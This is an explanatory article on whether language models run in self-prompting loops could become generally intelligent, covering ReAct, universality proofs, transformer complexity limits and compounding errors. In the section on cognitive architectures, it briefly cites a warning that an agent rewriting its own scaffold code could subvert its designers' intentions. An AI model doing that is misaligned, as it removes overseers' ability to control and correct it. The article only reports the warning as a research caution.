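# Whether a language model that prompts itself could amount to general intelligence

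## What it means for a language model to prompt itself

A self-prompting language model is a language model inside a program that feeds the model's output back to it as part of its next input. The program also carries out any actions specified in the output, adds their results to the next input, and repeats the cycle until the output indicates that the goal has been met. In spring 2023, hobbyists built such programs, including Auto-GPT and BabyAGI, around OpenAI's GPT-4. Some observers thought such a loop might turn an existing model into a general intelligence, meaning a system that can do, or learn to do, nearly all the mental tasks that people can.

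Such a system has two parts. The *underlying model* is the trained language model, whose weights the surrounding software leaves unchanged. The *scaffold* is all of that software, including the loop, instructions, tools, memory and checks. Many 2026 papers call it a "harness". AISafety.info, a site of introductory articles, describes "scaffold" as a fuzzy term and gives one definition as any structure that calls a language model as a subroutine. A model and scaffold working together towards a goal over many steps form an *agent*. The hopes of 2023 depend on how much of a capable agent's ability comes from the loop and how much from the model inside it.

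### One call to a language model

A language model continues text. Willison's *How coding agents work* gives the example of "the cat sat on the", which a model will almost certainly continue with "mat". The input text is called the *prompt*. Software splits it into *tokens*, units of about three quarters of an English word, and the model then produces new tokens one at a time until it marks its answer as complete or reaches a length limit. The *context window* is the maximum number of tokens the model can take into account in one call, including both the prompt and the answer.

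Nothing carries over from one call to the next. A chat seems to have a memory because the chat software stores the conversation and resends all of it with every new message. Anthropic's *Working with messages*, a guide for programmers, describes the company's interface as stateless in this sense and adds that the earlier replies need not come from the model. A programmer can invent them, and the model will continue from them as it would from its own.

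A call also does nothing in the outside world by itself. A model can write a *tool call*, such as a request to look up the weather in San Francisco, but the request is only text until another program detects it, runs the look-up and puts the result into a new prompt. Once the answer is complete, the model computes nothing further until somebody calls it again. This is also true of newer models, which get much more done in a single call by writing out long stretches of reasoning before they reply.

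### The smallest loop

A short program can make up for all of this, at least in form:

```
prompt = instructions + goal
repeat at most 20 times:
    reply = model(prompt)
    prompt = prompt + reply
    if reply contains finish[answer]:
        return answer
    result = run_tool(reply)
    prompt = prompt + result
```

The growing prompt serves as memory, the tool line lets the model act, and the repetition keeps it going past its first answer. The table below follows one small task through three calls. The question is shortened from a worked example in *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022).

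| Call | Text the model receives | Text the model writes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Goal: find out which magazine started first, Arthur's Magazine or First for Women. Write search[name] to look something up, finish[answer] to stop. | I need both dates. search[Arthur's Magazine] |
| 2 | Goal: find out which magazine started first, Arthur's Magazine or First for Women. Write search[name] to look something up, finish[answer] to stop. I need both dates. search[Arthur's Magazine] Result: American literary periodical, 1844–1846. | That one began in 1844. search[First for Women] |
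| 3 | Goal: find out which magazine started first, Arthur's Magazine or First for Women. Write search[name] to look something up, finish[answer] to stop. I need both dates. search[Arthur's Magazine] Result: American literary periodical, 1844–1846. That one began in 1844. search[First for Women] Result: woman's magazine, started in 1989. | 1844 is earlier than 1989. finish[Arthur's Magazine] |

By the third call, the model's input contains both dates only because the program put them there. The program did little else. The model worked out that it needed two dates, chose what to search for, picked the years out of the results, compared them and decided that it had finished. Nothing tested that last decision, because the loop has no *external check*, meaning a test of the work that does not rely on the model's own judgment. If the model had written finish[First for Women], the program would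 have returned that instead.

Willison's *A simple Python implementation of the ReAct pattern for LLMs*, from March 2023, implements a working loop around GPT-3.5 in a few dozen lines, with a calculator, a Wikipedia search and a search of his own blog as tools. In one sample run, the question was whether Willison had been to Madagascar. The blog search returned a post in which he mentions adding a museum in Antananarivo to a website he keeps. The model then wrote, in the format reserved for tool results, that he had visited the museum, and answered yes. He may well have been there, but the passage doesn't say so, and the loop had no way to detect the unsupported claim.

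In Willison's program the model writes only part of its next prompt, but Konwinski (2023) used the model's output as the entire next prompt. His first prompt told the model that it was a recursive function, listed a few variables, and asked for the same paragraph back with the variables advanced one step along the Fibonacci sequence. On the sixteenth call, the model gave 2504 instead of 2584. In some runs it got one number wrong and the next ones right, whereas a system adding the two previous numbers would have carried the error forward. Konwinski concluded that the model was imperfectly reciting a memorised sequence, not calculating it.

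Commercial agents use the same basic loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how OpenAI's programming agent queries the model, runs the tool call it gets back, appends the output and queries again, until a reply contains no tool call. Each old prompt is an exact prefix of the new one, as in the table. One user request can set off hundreds of tool calls, enough to fill the context window, so the program replaces a long history with a shorter stand-in when the token count passes a threshold. Other scaffolds use *external memory*, text stored outside the context window and brought back when it seems relevant, or hand part of a task to a *subagent*, a separate run of a model with a fresh context window. A product needs these additions, but *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition* (Willison, 2025) defines an agent without them, as a model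 that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal".

### ReAct, the research pattern behind the loop

The table alternates reasoning and action, a pattern that Yao and colleagues named ReAct. At step $t$, their agent has a context $c_t = (o_1, a_1, \ldots, a_{t-1}, o_t)$, the record of its observations and actions so far, and must choose an action from a set $A$. ReAct enlarges that set to $\hat{A} = A \cup L$, where $L$ is the space of language. An action from $L$, called a "thought", changes nothing outside the agent and brings back no observation. It only lengthens the context, $c_{t+1} = (c_t, \hat{a}_t)$, which the model reads at its next call.

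The experiments used PaLM-540B, a large Google model, with its weights frozen and one to six worked examples in the prompt. On ALFWorld, a text game about finding and moving household objects, the best set of examples gave 71% success with thoughts and 45% without them. On HotpotQA, which asks questions that require facts from several Wikipedia passages, the loop scored 27.4%, slightly below the 29.4% the model scored when it reasoned in a single call with no tools. In samples of the failures, invented facts accounted for 56% of the single-call failures and none of ReAct's. Reasoning errors accounted for 47% of ReAct's failures and 16% of the single-call failures. ReAct's reasoning errors included a new kind introduced by the loop, in which the model kept repeating the same thought and action.

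Other results in the ReAct paper show that whether the loop helped depended on the model. With the smaller PaLM models, of 8 and 62 billion parameters, ReAct prompting did worst of the four methods compared on HotpotQA, because the models could not learn both reasoning and acting from a handful of examples. After further training on 3,000 successful runs, these models did best with ReAct, though the loop itself had not changed.

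There is some doubt about why ReAct prompting helped even the large model. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) attributes the gains on tasks like ALFWorld to how closely the examples in the prompt resemble the task, and finds that small changes to the examples, such as synonyms, worsen performance. If that is right, part of what looked like planning was imitation of a solution a person had written. The criticism does not apply to the simpler benefit of a search tool, which lets a model find out things it does not know.

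By March 2023 the pattern had reached hobbyists. Willison (2023) linked to an essay on "AI in a loop" by Matt Webb, who noted that ChatGPT had cut the price of a call by 90%, which made repeated calls affordable.

### Three claims about loops and general intelligence

Arguments about self-prompting tend to conflate three claims. The boldest is that a simple loop around an existing model is already a general intelligence. This claim has the merit that anyone with access to the model can test it. But "an existing model" meant GPT-4 in 2023 and means a much stronger model now. If the claim became true of a later model, that would not show that the people who made it about GPT-4 were right.

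Someone who gives up on the simple loop may still hold that better scaffolds alone would be enough for general intelligence, with no improvement in the model. AISafety.info reports that some people at first expected progress in scaffolding to be almost trivial and perhaps to result in general intelligence, that this had not happened, and that the limits of scaffolding are unknown. The claim that scaffolds are enough is about language models only if the model does most of the cognitive work, since the definition of a scaffold also allows software that does all of that work itself and calls the model without needing it.

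A more modest view is that a loop is one necessary part of a system that also needs a stronger model. The LessWrong forum entry *Language model cognitive architecture* treats the model as a "cognitive engine" and lists what other components would have to add, with memory for past episodes as the main example. It also calls systems of this kind arguably a likely candidate for the first general intelligences. That forecast leaves open whether better scaffolds would be enough or the model must also improve. Researchers could test this by keeping the model fixed and measuring how far performance rises as the scaffold around it improves. If performance levels off and rises again only with a stronger model, that would support the modest view.

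### Two yardsticks

All three claims depend on what counts as general intelligence. One measure is breadth, meaning how much of the work that people do the system can also do. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) cites an expert survey that uses a demanding version of this measure, in which unaided machines must do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The other measure is how efficiently a system learns. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system turns its built-in knowledge and experience into skill at tasks, allowing for how hard it is to generalise to them. On this view, skill alone is weak evidence of intelligence, because unlimited practice or built-in knowledge can produce any level of skill.

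How a scaffolded model should be judged depends heavily on whether the test of general intelligence is breadth or learning. If it is breadth, the whole agent gets credit for whatever it finishes, even if a programmer wrote half the method into the instructions. If it is learning, those instructions count against the score as built-in knowledge. The model's fixed weights also matter then, because whatever the agent learns on the job exists only as text, which disappears with the context window unless the scaffold saves it.

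Aguilera Briones used several families of definition to test the claim that current systems are generally intelligent because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim passed under a definition based on performance, failed under one based on skill acquisition, and remained undecided under an economic one for lack of evidence that the systems replace labour. A single author chose the definitions and did the scoring, so the exercise illustrates how the answer depends on the definition more than it measures the systems. Its evidence also dates from 2024 and 2025, when the best competition entry on Chollet's ARC-AGI puzzles scored 24%.

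Recent results have made it much harder for sceptics to rely on learning as the test of general intelligence. Buntz (2026) explains in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter* that ARC-AGI-3 puts an agent into unfamiliar games without instructions and leaves it to infer the rules and the goal. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% in a standard scaffold, which lets it carry forward notes of its choosing, and 99.9% in one that also preserves its hidden reasoning between calls and condenses long histories. The model needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of the levels. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, it still scored 96.7% in the second scaffold with its reasoning effort set to none. The 37-point gap between the scaffolds is strong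 evidence that the loop affects what the model can do. But much of what the second scaffold preserves is the model's own earlier work, so the software doesn't account for the whole gap. Chollet also ties any measure of intelligence to a scope of tasks, which here is a set of games, and an agent could master all of them and still be useless at keeping a company's accounts.

### What each kind of evidence can show

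Theoretical arguments, such as the proof that a model with external memory can in principle compute anything a computer can, remove supposed barriers but don't establish whether a real model would reach general intelligence in usable time. Users' reports that the 2023 systems repeatedly failed at ordinary tasks can refute the claim that a simple loop was already enough, but they provide little evidence about scaffolds nobody had built yet. Benchmarks measure the performance of the whole agent, as does the *50% time horizon*, the length of task, in the time a skilled human needs, that an agent completes half the time. Neither separates the model's contribution from the loop's. To do that, researchers have to hold the model fixed and vary the scaffold, or the reverse. Even then, any ceiling they find applies only to the scaffolds they tried, though systems that rewrite their own scaffolds widen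 the search. Observing agents in real use gives the best view of the breadth of their abilities, but people choose the tasks and often step in to help. Past predictions provide the least evidence about the machines themselves, but they do show which forecasters' understanding of the loop and the model led them to expect what then happened.

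## The theoretical case that a loop supplies what the model lacks

The idea of making an agent by wrapping software around a language model is older than GPT-4. GPT-3, which OpenAI introduced in May 2020, had neither memory of past interactions nor the ability to pursue a goal. That August, Gao (2020) proposed in *Building AGI Using Language Models* that ordinary software could provide both, while the model provided knowledge of the world.

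### A search program around a model of the world

Gao's argument starts from how a language model learns. Training lowers the model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text. The lowest possible loss is the entropy of the text, $H(X) = -\mathbb{E}[\log P(X)]$, the unpredictability that remains even for a perfect predictor. Most of the early gains come from learning spelling and grammar. Once a model has nearly mastered them, it can improve only by predicting what people would do and what would happen next, which requires some model of the world. Anyone can then use that world model by describing a situation and asking the language model to continue it.

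The design builds an agent out of such questions:

1. The software describes the current situation and asks the model for a list of possible actions.
2. It asks what a series of actions would achieve. Gao's example goal is to collect paperclips, so one prompt describes spending $100 on the cheapest paperclips on eBay and asks how many there will be.
3. It repeats these questions to play out many imagined sequences, averages the results that follow each first action, and picks the action with the best average. This is Monte Carlo tree search, a method familiar from game-playing programs.
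4. It asks the model to break the chosen action into smaller goals, and then to turn those into code, commands or key presses.
5. It asks the model to summarise what came back. The summary joins a running text that serves as the agent's state, and the model prunes this text from time to time to make room.

A ReAct loop follows a single line of action, whereas this program would compare many before doing anything.

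Gao thought the assumption most likely to be wrong was that larger models would have better world models. He expected future models to come close to the minimum loss, but wrote that nobody knew how close they would need to be. GPT-3 modelled the world too poorly for the design to work, so he called it a thought experiment, though also "a concrete path to proto-AGI that has a non-negligible chance of working".

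The search step makes the world model's accuracy matter even more than Gao's caveat implies, because a program that picks the plan with the highest estimate tends to pick an overestimate. Suppose ten plans would each yield 100 paperclips, and the model's estimates scatter around 100 with a standard deviation of 20. The highest of the ten estimates will average about 131. Averaging over more imagined runs reduces random scatter, but it doesn't remove a mistake the model makes every time. If the model always treats a fraudulent listing as genuine, every imagined purchase from it will succeed.

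Some recent planners have a similar structure. In *Cognitive Models and AI Algorithms Provide Templates for Designing Language Agents*, Liu, Arumugam and colleagues (2026) describe a planner that uses separate model calls to split up the task, propose actions, predict and evaluate their results, watch for errors and coordinate the other calls. It chooses among actions with a tree search. They report strong results on problems such as the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle with discs and pegs. Each move in that puzzle has a certain result, which makes it the easiest case for a design that depends on prediction. Gao's argument is therefore best read as supporting the modest view that a loop is necessary but also needs a good enough model.

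### How much one pass can compute

Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks that send their input through a fixed number of layers. Each layer processes all the tokens at once, but only after the previous layer has finished. One pass through the layers produces one token and takes the same number of sequential steps whether the question is easy or hard. A single call to the model that returns 500 tokens involves 500 passes, and each pass can use the tokens that earlier passes produced.

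Complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require, makes this limit precise. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys results that compare transformers with circuits, which are networks of simple logic gates. A circuit's size is its number of gates, and its depth is the longest path from input to output. The class $\mathsf{TC}^0$ contains the problems that can be solved by circuits of AND, OR, NOT and majority gates whose depth is constant and whose size grows at most polynomially with the input length $n$. A transformer that answers in one pass and stores its numbers with about $\log n$ bits can solve only problems in this class. Researchers prove this by building a small, constant-depth circuit for each operation inside a layer and joining the circuits together. Because the number of layers is constant, the whole circuit also has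 constant depth.

Problems in which every step depends on the one before, such as following five cups through a long list of shuffles, probably lie outside $\mathsf{TC}^0$. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) lists simulating a finite-state machine and deciding whether two points in a network are connected among the problems that transformers cannot solve perfectly at scale in one pass, even with ideal weights. *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought* (2023) reaches a similar result for arithmetic and equations. For any number of layers, and any width that grows polynomially with the problem, there is a problem size at which no such transformer can give the answer directly.

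These impossibility results depend on an assumption that nobody has proved. The known relations are

$$\mathsf{TC}^0 \subseteq \mathsf{LOGSPACE} \subseteq \mathsf{PTIME},$$

where $\mathsf{LOGSPACE}$ contains the problems a computer can solve with very little working memory and $\mathsf{PTIME}$ those it can solve in polynomial time. As Kolaitis and Sengupta point out, $\mathsf{TC}^0$ and $\mathsf{PTIME}$ could still turn out to be equal, though researchers believe that $\mathsf{PTIME}$ is much larger.

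Writing down intermediate steps, known as chain of thought, raises the limit. The table combines results from Kolaitis and Sengupta's survey that are based on slightly different idealised versions of the transformer.

| Intermediate tokens for an input of length $n$ | What the transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in $\mathsf{TC}^0$ |
| About $\log n$ | Still only problems in $\mathsf{TC}^0$ |
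| About $n$ | Everything computable in linear time, and nothing that needs more than quadratic time |
| A polynomial in $n$ | Exactly the problems in $\mathsf{PTIME}$ |
| No limit | Anything a computer can compute |

Each extra token adds another pass through all the layers, and later passes can read that token as a stored result. With $L$ layers and $T$ intermediate tokens, the longest chain of dependent layers grows from $L$ to $L(T+1)$. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) proves that with $T$ steps, a constant-depth transformer can solve any problem that a circuit of size $T$ can solve. In its experiments, intermediate steps greatly improved accuracy at combining permutations (the cup problem in mathematical form), especially for models with few layers.

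Evidence from ordinary language models is less clear. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) describes a 2021 experiment in which a model with 6 billion parameters scored 20.6% on school mathematics problems when it wrote out its steps and 5.2% when trained to answer without them. These problems take only a few steps, so theorems about ever-larger inputs don't strictly apply to them. The written steps may have helped for another reason, such as resembling worked solutions in the training data. The same paper cites a test of Codex, an OpenAI model for writing programs, in which the success rate fell by a factor of two to three with each additional operation a program had to chain together. But Codex wrote each program over many passes, so accumulated errors would explain the drop at least as well as a limit on what the model can compute in one pass.

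Even if the theory is right, it shows only a need for more sequential computation, and a self-prompting loop is just one way to get it. A model can also write out long reasoning within a single call before it replies, or repeat its layers internally. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) proves that a transformer whose depth grows with $\log n$ can decide whether a path connects two points in a directed network, which the same number of written steps probably cannot achieve. Unlike either method, an outer loop can continue after a call reaches its length limit and can bring in tool results that internal reasoning could not produce.

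### A language model as the processor of a universal computer

The context window imposes a separate limit. A model that reads at most $N$ tokens can receive only finitely many different inputs. If it also always gives the same reply to the same input, a model running on its own output must eventually stop or repeat itself. In computing theory, such a system is a finite automaton. Schuurmans (2023), in *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, proved that adding an external memory removes this limit for an existing model, Google's Flan-U-PaLM 540B, without changing its weights.

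The proof makes the model imitate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. A Turing machine has a tape of cells, a head that reads one cell at a time, and a finite set of states. At each step it looks up its state $q$ and the symbol $\sigma$ under the head in a table,

$$f(q,\sigma) = (\sigma', m, q'),$$

which gives the symbol to write, the direction to move and the next state. A *universal* Turing machine can run any program if the program is written on its tape. Schuurmans chose one called $U_{15,2}$, which needs only 15 states and two symbols.

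His software stores text under named labels. One label, `op`, holds the next prompt, another holds the position of the head, and each tape cell has a label of its own. The program then repeats one cycle:

1. Fetch the prompt stored under `op`.
2. Insert the symbol from the current tape cell into it.
3. Send the prompt to the model.
4. Find the assignments in the reply and carry them out, which changes the tape cell, the position and `op`.
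5. Stop if `op` now contains the word `halt`, and otherwise start again.

Schuurmans deliberately kept this software weak. Apart from the memory, it does only pattern matching and counting that a finite automaton could do, so the computing power cannot come from the surrounding code.

Each of the 15 states has its own prompt, which begins with worked examples of conditions and assignments. The prompt for state A then essentially sets the result to "write 0, move right, go to B", changes it to "write 1, move right, go to A" if the symbol is 1, and ends with an instruction to give the result. The model has to decide whether the condition holds and copy the correct line. Here are three cycles on a tape that starts as 0 0 1, with the head on the first cell.

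| Cycle | State | Symbol read | Model's reply, in words | Tape afterwards | Head |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0 | Write 0, move right, go to B | 0 0 1 | Cell 2 |
| 2 | B | 0 | Write 1, move right, go to C | 0 1 1 | Cell 3 |
| 3 | C | 1 | Write 0, move left, go to E | 0 1 0 | Cell 2 |

Fifteen states and two symbols give 30 combinations, but one state acts the same way on both symbols, which leaves 29 prompts to test. Schuurmans ran all 29 with the model set to always choose its most probable token, and every reply was correct. If the stored tape, position and state match those of $U_{15,2}$ before a cycle, a correct reply makes them match afterwards, so by induction they match at every later step.

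Schuurmans tried other models that failed to give the needed replies. He also could not get reliable answers to conditions of the form "if this, then that, otherwise something else", so he rewrote them all in a simpler form. A universal machine with fewer states needed three conditions per state, and he couldn't make a direct version of it work.

### Universality without a separate memory

A sceptic could object that the pattern-matching software still did part of the computing. Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024), in *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, conceded that this weakened the earlier result and set out to do without the software. They used the model's own text as the memory. The model reads a short window at the start of a long string, its reply goes on the end, and the window moves forward by one symbol. Every symbol eventually comes round again,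 so the system can return to anything it has stored.

This procedure matches a Lag system, an old model of computation whose rules determine which symbols to append after reading a given group of symbols. The 2024 paper constructs a Lag system that simulates $U_{15,2}$ with 2,027 rules, each of which reads two symbols. Some rules append two symbols instead of one, so the string, which serves as the memory, can grow. Given a single set of instructions, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro applied all 2,027 rules correctly.

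"Without external memory" needs some qualification, though, because the string can be far longer than the context window, so something outside the model has to store it and move the window along. The procedure also shows the model the oldest text not yet processed, whereas chat software normally shows it the most recent text. The labelled memory and the parsing code are gone, but the procedure still needs a very simple loop.

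In *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding* (2026), Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans cut the number of rules to 1,857 and repeated the demonstration with Meta's Llama 4. They then did the same with untrained networks that had random weights. Instead of writing instructions, they trained a codebook to translate between the Lag system's symbols and the random network's inputs and outputs. Networks of several designs executed every rule correctly if they were above a certain size.

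### Why universality does not show that the model would find the program

The universality results show that for every computation, there is some text that would make the loop carry it out. The proofs do not address the hope of 2023 that a person could state a goal in ordinary words and the model would work out the rest. In Schuurmans's first construction, the model contributes 29 replies, and a 29-line lookup table could replace it. A person has to put everything specific to a task on the tape.

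There may be a tape that would make this system generally intelligent, if a computer can be intelligent at all. But the same would be true of a cheap laptop with enough storage, and in both cases the intelligence would come from the program. Running the program this way would also be slow, because each step of the Turing machine takes a model call. At one call a second, a million steps would take more than eleven days.

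The 2026 work on random networks makes the gap especially clear. If an untrained network is universal, then universality cannot be what distinguishes a capable language model from a useless one. Lewandowski and colleagues accept this and argue that training improves *programmability*, the ease of finding a prompt that produces the desired behaviour. They also conclude that when language models fail at reasoning, the cause is the prompt and not an inherent computational limit. That seems fair as a claim about what is possible in principle, but a self-prompting agent has to write its own prompts, so if it cannot find the right one, it fails at the task.

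The proofs also rely on exhaustive testing, which an agent's users can't do. Schuurmans could guarantee an unlimited computation by testing 29 prompts because the machine never receives any others. An agent planning a trip or repairing a program receives prompts that nobody has seen before. The general problem is how to relate results about what transformers can express to what trained models actually do, which Kolaitis and Sengupta name as a central challenge for their field.

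### The natural-language computer

In April 2023, while hobbyists were sharing the first self-prompting programs, two analogies made these ideas more practical. In one, a scaffolded model is a computer that operates on text instead of bits. The model is the processor, the context window is the working memory, and external memory is the disk. Prompts are the instructions, tools connect the machine to the outside world, and a scaffold that chains many calls is a program.

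Schuurmans had already compared his model to a processor, but his instructions were terse assignments with exactly one correct result. On a natural-language computer, "summarise these documents" is a single instruction. A programmer can add an operation by describing it, which makes the machine far more flexible than an ordinary computer. There may also be a great deal of undiscovered software for existing models, because designing a scaffold costs almost nothing compared with training a model.

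The analogy fails because a language model is less reliable than a digital processor. A processor's operations have exact definitions and almost never fail, so programmers can build layers of software on it without thinking about the hardware. An instruction to a language model such as "summarise" has no exact definition. Many different summaries are acceptable, and their quality varies with the model and the wording of the prompt. Even with randomness turned off, the same prompt can produce different text on different runs, because the hardware may do its arithmetic in a different order.

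A long chain of unreliable operations is itself unreliable, because each step adds another chance of error. Error-correcting codes can restore a flipped bit in stored data because the bit had a definite original value. A summary has no such original, so the same method can't repair one that leaves out a date a later step will need. A scaffold can have the model write several summaries and compare them, but it then relies on the model to recognise which is best.

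The analogy therefore gives scaffolds less support than it first seems to. If the model is the processor, a better program can get more out of it, but how reliably the model carries out each instruction limits how elaborate a useful program can be. On this view, ambitious scaffolds built around the models of early 2023 were likely to run into trouble, and the same scaffolds might work with a better model.

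### Executive function and episodic memory

The other analogy of April 2023 compares the agent to a human mind. In this analogy, the language model is like a person's quick, automatic thinking, and software supplies two abilities the model lacks. The first is *executive function*, psychologists' term for how people direct their own thinking by setting goals, checking progress and shifting attention. The second is *episodic memory*, the memory of particular past events.

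*Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (Sumers, Yao and colleagues, 2024) traces designs of this kind back to production systems, sets of rules that each pair a condition with an action, such as turning on the furnace when the temperature drops below 70 degrees. Researchers later combined such rules with memory, perception and a procedure for choosing actions, and called the result a cognitive architecture. Soar, one of the best known, keeps its current situation and goals in working memory and has separate long-term stores for facts, past experiences and rules. Interest in these systems declined because they needed many hand-written rules and worked only in domains that people could describe in formal logic. A language model eases both problems because it operates on any text and has learned from the internet what usually follows a given piece of text.

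Sumers and colleagues apply the same scheme to language agents in a framework called CoALA, which describes an agent by its memory, its possible actions and how it chooses between them. In CoALA, an agent's rules are partly in the model's weights and partly in the scaffold's code. An agent could learn by rewriting that code, but *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* warns that this is much riskier than storing new facts or experiences, because it can introduce bugs or let the agent subvert its designers' intentions.

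Proponents hoped in 2023 that the added abilities would strengthen one another. Suppose an agent fails to place an order in an unfamiliar web shop. Executive function would identify which step went wrong, and episodic memory would retrieve an earlier order in which a similar step had succeeded. People work this way, and each part is easy to imitate in software. The scaffold prompts the model to check whether a subgoal is complete or its recent steps look repetitive, and it searches stored text for passages that resemble the current situation.

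It is hard to predict how much this adds, because in most such designs the executive is another call to the same model. When people use a chatbot, they provide the executive function themselves by noticing a bad answer and asking again. If the software has the model do this instead, the judgment is only as good as the model's. In Willison's test run, the model inferred a visit to Madagascar from a post about a museum there. A second call to check whether the answer was well supported might have caught the mistake or repeated it. An external check, such as running code, avoids this problem, but many everyday goals have no such check.

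The names can also be taken too literally, since a searchable text file labelled "episodic memory" does not do everything human memory does. *The Missing Knowledge Layer in Cognitive Architectures for AI Agents* (2026) objects that CoALA treats facts and experiences as different kinds of memory but gives no separate rules for updating them. It argues that a fact should stay until better evidence replaces it, while an experience should fade unless it leads to a lasting change in behaviour. Liu and colleagues add that CoALA leaves open how to build the agents it describes. CoALA provides a useful vocabulary, but it does not predict how well an agent with all the listed parts would perform.

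### Questions for experiment

None of these arguments estimates how often a particular model chooses a sensible next step, which matters greatly to the case for self-prompting, but they can be tested. If Gao was right about world models, adding a search program should help a strong model more than a weak one, and might even harm a weak one where its estimates are consistently wrong. If models mainly lack sequential computation, one that reasons at length within a single call should gain less from an outer loop than one that answers at once. Researchers can test the appeal to executive function by having a model check its own work, then replacing that check with an external one. If the results improve greatly, the model's judgment was the weak point, and more rounds of self-criticism would be unlikely to fix it.

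## How errors build up over many steps, and when they can be corrected

Suppose an agent has to take $n$ steps, each step succeeds with probability $p$ regardless of what came before, and a single failed step ruins the task. The agent's chance of finishing is then

$$P(\text{success}) = \underbrace{p \times p \times \cdots \times p}_{n\ \text{times}} = p^n.$$

An agent that gets 99% of its steps right completes a 100-step task with probability $0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$. For an even chance, it would need to get each step right with probability $0.5^{1/100} \approx 0.993$. A chatbot's user would hardly notice the difference between 99% and 99.3%, but over 100 steps it raises the chance of success from 37% to 50%.

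The same formula gives the longest task an agent can complete with a chosen probability $s$. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, write it as

$$H_s(p) \approx \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}.$$

With $s = 0.5$, this gives 69 steps at 99% accuracy, 693 at 99.9% and 6,931 at 99.99%. The AI researcher Yann LeCun made similar assumptions in a 2023 debate, where one of his slides was titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". Sinha and colleagues are more hopeful, arguing that improvements in a model that barely register on single-question tests can greatly lengthen the tasks it completes. If they are right, a loop that was useless with one model might work with a slightly better one, with no change to the software.

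### Voting on each step

Software can also reduce the error rate. Suppose the scaffold sends each step to the model three times and keeps the answer that at least two replies agree on. The step succeeds if all three replies are right or exactly two are:

$$p_{\text{vote}} = p^3 + 3p^2(1-p).$$

For $p = 0.99$ this is about 0.9997, so the chance of completing 100 steps becomes $0.9997^{100} \approx 0.97$. The scaffold has raised that chance from 37% to 97% with the same model, using three times as much computation.

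The calculation assumes that errors are independent, which they often aren't. Repeated calls share the model's training and its prompt, including anything misleading in that prompt, so they are likely to share mistakes. Suppose the 99% is an average over 100 kinds of step, and the model always gets 99 of them right and always gets one wrong. On that one, all three replies contain the same mistake, so the majority answer is wrong. If the model is right only 40% of the time on a step and its wrong replies are all the same, voting lowers the success rate to 35%.

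The scaffold must also detect when two answers agree. This is easy when the answers are numbers or moves in a game. Two working programs will almost never match word for word, but software can run both on the same inputs and compare the outputs. For summaries, the scaffold has to use a model to judge whether they mean the same thing, which adds another step that can fail.

### Errors that lead to more errors

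The formula also assumes that $p$ stays the same throughout a task. Sinha and colleagues tested this assumption with a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. The prompt contains a dictionary that gives each of 100 five-letter words a whole number between −99 and 99. At each turn the model receives one word, looks up its number, adds it to a running total and reports the new total. The main experiment used open models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, with up to 32 billion parameters. The models had to answer without writing out their reasoning.

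All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. But even for the best of them, Qwen3-32B, the chance of having made no errors fell below 50% within 15 turns. At a constant 99% accuracy per turn, that would have taken about 69 turns. The models stayed near perfect over long runs when they only had to look up numbers or only had to add two numbers, so the difficulty came from keeping the running total up to date.

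The decline could come from the growing length of the context or from the mistakes in it. To separate these effects, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones containing a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at the hundredth turn. They counted an update as correct if it followed from the previous total, even if that total was wrong. With an error-free history, the smaller models still did worse than on the first turn, so length alone lowers their accuracy. Models with more than 200 billion parameters stayed close to perfect with an error-free history, but errors in the history lowered their accuracy too.

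Sinha and colleagues call this *self-conditioning*. A likely cause is that language models learn to continue text in keeping with what came before, so a series of wrong totals makes another wrong total more likely. This is a particular problem for a self-prompting loop because it puts the model's output back into its prompt. The effect may partly explain why ReAct agents repeated the same thought and action, and why Auto-GPT's users saw it go in circles. Sinha and colleagues used descriptions of failed runs on three agent benchmarks to judge how often something similar had happened, and put it at about 20% of failures on GAIA, 33% on WebShop and 48% on ALFWorld. They acknowledge that deciding which steps were mistakes is subjective in these tasks.

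Reasoning models, which write out long reasoning before they answer, did much better. With reasoning switched on, Qwen3 models were about as accurate at turn 100 after an entirely wrong history as after a correct one. Their training rewards correct results, which may weaken their tendency to produce the most likely continuation. The software also removed their earlier reasoning from the history, so they may have worked out each answer from scratch. Non-reasoning models also improved when the researchers cut old turns from the context, which suggests that a scaffold can provide some of the benefit by itself. Cutting old turns works for a running total because the latest total contains everything the next step needs, but an agent repairing a large program needs more of its history.

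Reasoning also let models do far more in one reply. When Sinha and colleagues asked for the total of a whole list at once, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could not handle more than six words without writing out steps. GPT-5 reached 2,176 words with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. By the $p^n$ formula, GPT-5's result corresponds to about one error in 9,750 steps.

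### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) combined voting with a prompt that contained almost no history. The task was the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, whose shortest solution takes $2^{20} - 1 = 1{,}048{,}575$ moves. In earlier tests, leading models that had to produce the whole solution themselves succeeded reliably only up to five or six disks.

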